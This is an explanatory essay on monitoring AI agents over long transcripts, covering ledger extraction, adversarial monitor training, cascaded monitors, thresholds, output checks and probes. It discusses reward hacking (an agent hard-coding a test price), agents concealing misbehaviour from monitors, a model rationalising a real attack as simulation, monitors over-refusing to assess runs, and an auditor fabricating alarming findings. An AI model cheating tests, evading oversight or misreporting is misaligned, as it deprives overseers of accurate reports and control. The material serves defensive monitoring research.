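The transcripts in Arike and colleagues' experiments were only about 1,000 to 40,000 tokens long, and the researchers weren't ready to recommend the method for practical use. In a 500,000-token session, the extractor itself might suffer from dilution. To keep each reading short, an overseer could run the extractor on separate pieces of the transcript and send all the excerpts to one evaluator, which could still compare distant passages.

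### Recording facts before judging them

An extractor has to decide what is suspicious, so a good excuse can mislead it. *Paranoid Monitors* tested a method that postpones that decision. One model reads the whole record and writes a ledger, a structured list of relevant facts. A second model reads only the ledger, applies a set of rules and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

The agent had to read a user's emails, find out how much she owed her friends, and pay them. In the bad runs, it might pay an address one letter wrong, pay the wrong person, split up a prohibited payment, or spend from a budget the user had ruled out. Yang and colleagues lengthened the runs with extra email and file searches and made a matching honest version of each. The monitors saw the agent's actions and tool results but not its reasoning.

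An ordinary monitor that read the whole record scored some honest runs higher than bad ones once the record passed 30,000 tokens. Above 50,000 tokens, the average gap between honest and bad runs almost disappeared, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the ledger kept it above 1.5 points for most of the four violations. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest of the seven models, gained little on the harder violations, so a monitor has to be reasonably capable for the ledger to help.

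The average gap between the scores of honest and bad runs doesn't determine the catch rate. If every honest run scored 2 and the bad runs were split evenly between 3 and 4, the gap would be 1.5, and a threshold of 3 would catch every bad run without false alarms. If every honest run scored 1, three in eight bad runs scored 5 and the rest scored 1, the gap would still be 1.5, but the monitor could catch only 37.5% of bad runs without false alarms.

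The monitors also differed in their instructions, as well as in their number of stages. For each violation, the researchers told the first model which facts to record, whereas the ordinary monitor had to look for suspicious behaviour in general. The ordinary monitor's instructions also stated that actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious, which may have made it less likely to flag payments from a forbidden budget. The ledger improved every model's results on that violation, but more specific instructions in a single stage might have produced some of the same gain.

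To check for all four violations, an overseer has to combine those instructions or spend more compute by having the first model read the record four times. Misbehaviour that none of the instructions cover may never appear in the ledger.

For the shipping trace, a useful entry would be: "The test expects 14.50 for a 3 kg parcel to Norway. The agent added a line that returns 14.50 for exactly those inputs. The rate table is unchanged." This leaves out the agent's excuse but gives the judge the evidence of cheating. The entry "The agent edited the shipping function and the test now passes" would be just as neutral and accurate, but it would omit that evidence.

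Yang and colleagues saw a version of this problem with the split payments. Ordinary monitors often refused to assess those runs, apparently because they misclassified the task as a request to help with money laundering. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 87% of the time even above 50,000 tokens. The ledger's neutral wording prevented the refusals, but it sometimes made the pattern look so ordinary that the second model gave it a low score.

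A ledger should help most when the evidence is in many small parts, because it can list several payments side by side for the judge to add up. Pramod and colleagues cite a related finding by Hills and colleagues. When an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes, giving monitors more history didn't solve the problem, but a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs could detect the task.

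### Training a better reader

All these methods change what a monitor reads. A developer can also train the monitor to read better, though Martin and Roger found that training on planted commands mostly helped with very similar commands.

In *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*, Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026) trained a second model to conceal misbehaviour from the monitor, then trained the monitor on the cases it had missed. The monitor became substantially harder to deceive, including for six models that had played no part in the training, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of task.

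The monitor's ordinary detection improved only modestly, including on unfamiliar data. That matters because most buried steps may be accidental. The training is expensive up front but needn't make the finished monitor more expensive to run. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) envisages spending $10–100 million to produce extremely good monitors for coding agents. It argues that spending more can improve monitors because researchers can generate almost unlimited test cases, repeat the contest between concealment and detection many times, and measure the results.

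Unlimited test cases are useful only if they resemble real misbehaviour. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated the attacks. A gain measured on one set of generated traces could therefore be much larger or smaller in real use.

Training a monitor to find more problems can also teach it to invent them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models and find behaviours the researchers had planted in them. When they rewarded it for findings that looked concerning, it learned to make up alarming ones.

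Results improved when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of the training used models with no planted behaviour. The small auditor then matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 overall, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. These auditors held conversations instead of reading traces, but a trained monitor probably also needs plenty of honest traces to avoid false alarms.

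### Passing suspicious cases to a stronger monitor

Even a well-trained monitor can't catch steps it never reads, and cost can limit how much it reads. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. Ferrao and Kumar trained small monitors that give a probability of harm without first writing any reasoning. Across six benchmarks, the larger monitor separated harmful runs from honest ones about as well as the strongest reasoning monitor, at 1/229 of the cost.

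At their on-demand price for renting a chip, this monitor could read a 500,000-token session once for about two cents. To check every action, it can save its work on the earlier text and process only what is new. This makes it much harder to justify reading only part of a session to save money.

But it reads only the visible messages, actions and tool outputs, so it can't find a step that appears only in the agent's private reasoning. It also did much worse on harder material and missed most of the reward hacks by other agents. Ferrao and Kumar recommend it as a first check, backed by a stronger one.

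Suppose 100 of 10,000 tasks involve cheating. A cheap monitor reads all of them, catches 95% of the cheating and flags 10% of the honest tasks, so it passes on 1,085 cases. A strong monitor reads only those cases, catches 90% of the remaining cheating and flags 1% of the honest tasks. Together they catch about 86 of the 100 cheating cases and raise about 10 false alarms. If the cheap monitor costs 1/229 as much per task as the strong one, using both costs about 11% as much as having the strong monitor read everything.

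If the cheap monitor catches only 30% of cheats that depend on a buried sentence, the pair catches at most 30% of them, however good the strong monitor is. A second stage is good at removing false alarms, as it was in Anthropic's auto mode, but it can't recover cheats that the first stage didn't pass on. To catch more cheats, the developer can set the first threshold low and pay more for the second stage, or have the strong monitor read a random sample of unflagged traces, or do both.

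A first stage works best when it searches for something definite. Anthropic used an AI agent to search its transcripts for cases in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests. The search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, and a later check of that set revealed a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, starting with a scan for signs of internet access such as public IP addresses. A scan like that can cover a huge amount of text because it doesn't have to judge conduct, but it would not have found the sentence about Norway.

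Monitors usually escalate suspicious cases to a person, as OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents does (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Human reviewers need the original passages as well as the monitor's explanation, because otherwise they may accept the same excuse the monitor did.

### Checking the work itself

Some excuses fail when tested. If the overseer runs the shipping function on 20 parcels that the agent has never seen, the wrong prices will reveal the problem whatever the trace contains. The check takes little work because the overseer only needs correct prices for those parcels. It raises a false alarm only if one of those prices is wrong or an honest repair has an ordinary bug.

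Checking results works less well when the harm isn't in the result. An agent could repair a function properly but copy a customer's data to the wrong place while doing so. The overseer would need records that the agent didn't write, such as logs of network connections, file changes and permissions. If the agent copied the data in many small transfers, someone would also have to combine those records.

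One of the incidents at Anthropic involved an excuse that outside records could have tested. According to the letter from Rep. Casar's office, the company's Mythos 5 model correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A monitor reading this reasoning might have found it plausible, particularly if the monitor also believed the session was a test. A record showing a connection to the public internet would have contradicted it. The letter criticises Anthropic for not giving evidence from outside the transcripts that could rule out such cases.

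### Comparing a trace with the agent's honest work

The monitor should flag the shipping trace, even though it scores only 12 out of 100, if the same agent's honest traces of about that length nearly always score below 5. Setting a separate threshold for each agent in this way helped Shiromani and Richter's monitor catch nearly all the live cheating in their test.

If honest traces get higher scores as they get longer, the developer also needs to adjust the threshold for length. They can do this by grouping honest traces by length and setting a threshold for each group. This requires no extra reading of new traces, but each group needs enough honest traces. In a group of 300, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the three highest scores, so one unusual trace can move it a lot.

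The traces assumed to be honest must also actually be honest. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 traces and 30 contain cheating that nobody noticed. If those 30 have the highest scores, a threshold that flags 1% of the collection will flag only ten of them, and the monitor will miss cases like the other 20. Independently checking the results is a good way to find and remove the cheating traces before setting the threshold.

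A threshold that looks good in a published test may also do worse on new traces. When Pramod and colleagues set thresholds on a separate group of honest traces instead of picking the best thresholds afterwards, the share of split-up attacks that one model's monitors flagged at the right time fell by about 12 percentage points on average. No threshold can help if the excuse, or the amount of surrounding text, has lowered a cheating trace's score to the level of honest traces.

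### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe measures the agent's internal activity, so it doesn't depend on how the agent describes what it is doing. If the agent writes in its trace that the fixed price is a temporary placeholder while a probe detects signs of deception, that is a good reason to send the case to a stronger monitor. Probes might also detect steps that the agent never wrote down.

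Ferrao and Kumar note that running a probe adds almost no computation, because it reuses what the agent computes anyway. But the overseer needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have, and changes in the model's internal activity can make a probe unreliable. Probes can have few false alarms, at least as part of a larger system. Ferrao and Kumar cite work by Cunningham and colleagues, who used probes alongside other classifiers on production traffic and refused only 0.05% of it.

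Long traces are hard for probes to handle too. A simple probe scores every token, and the developer has to combine thousands of scores into one. Averaging dilutes a short signal, while taking the highest score lets any benign token cause a false alarm. If the signal is weak but present throughout the trace, averaging works better. Researchers have designed probes for long inputs, but an overseer still has to test them at the lengths the agent produces.

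Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now gives this kind of monitoring high priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that one reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team has made progress with tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in production. But Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.
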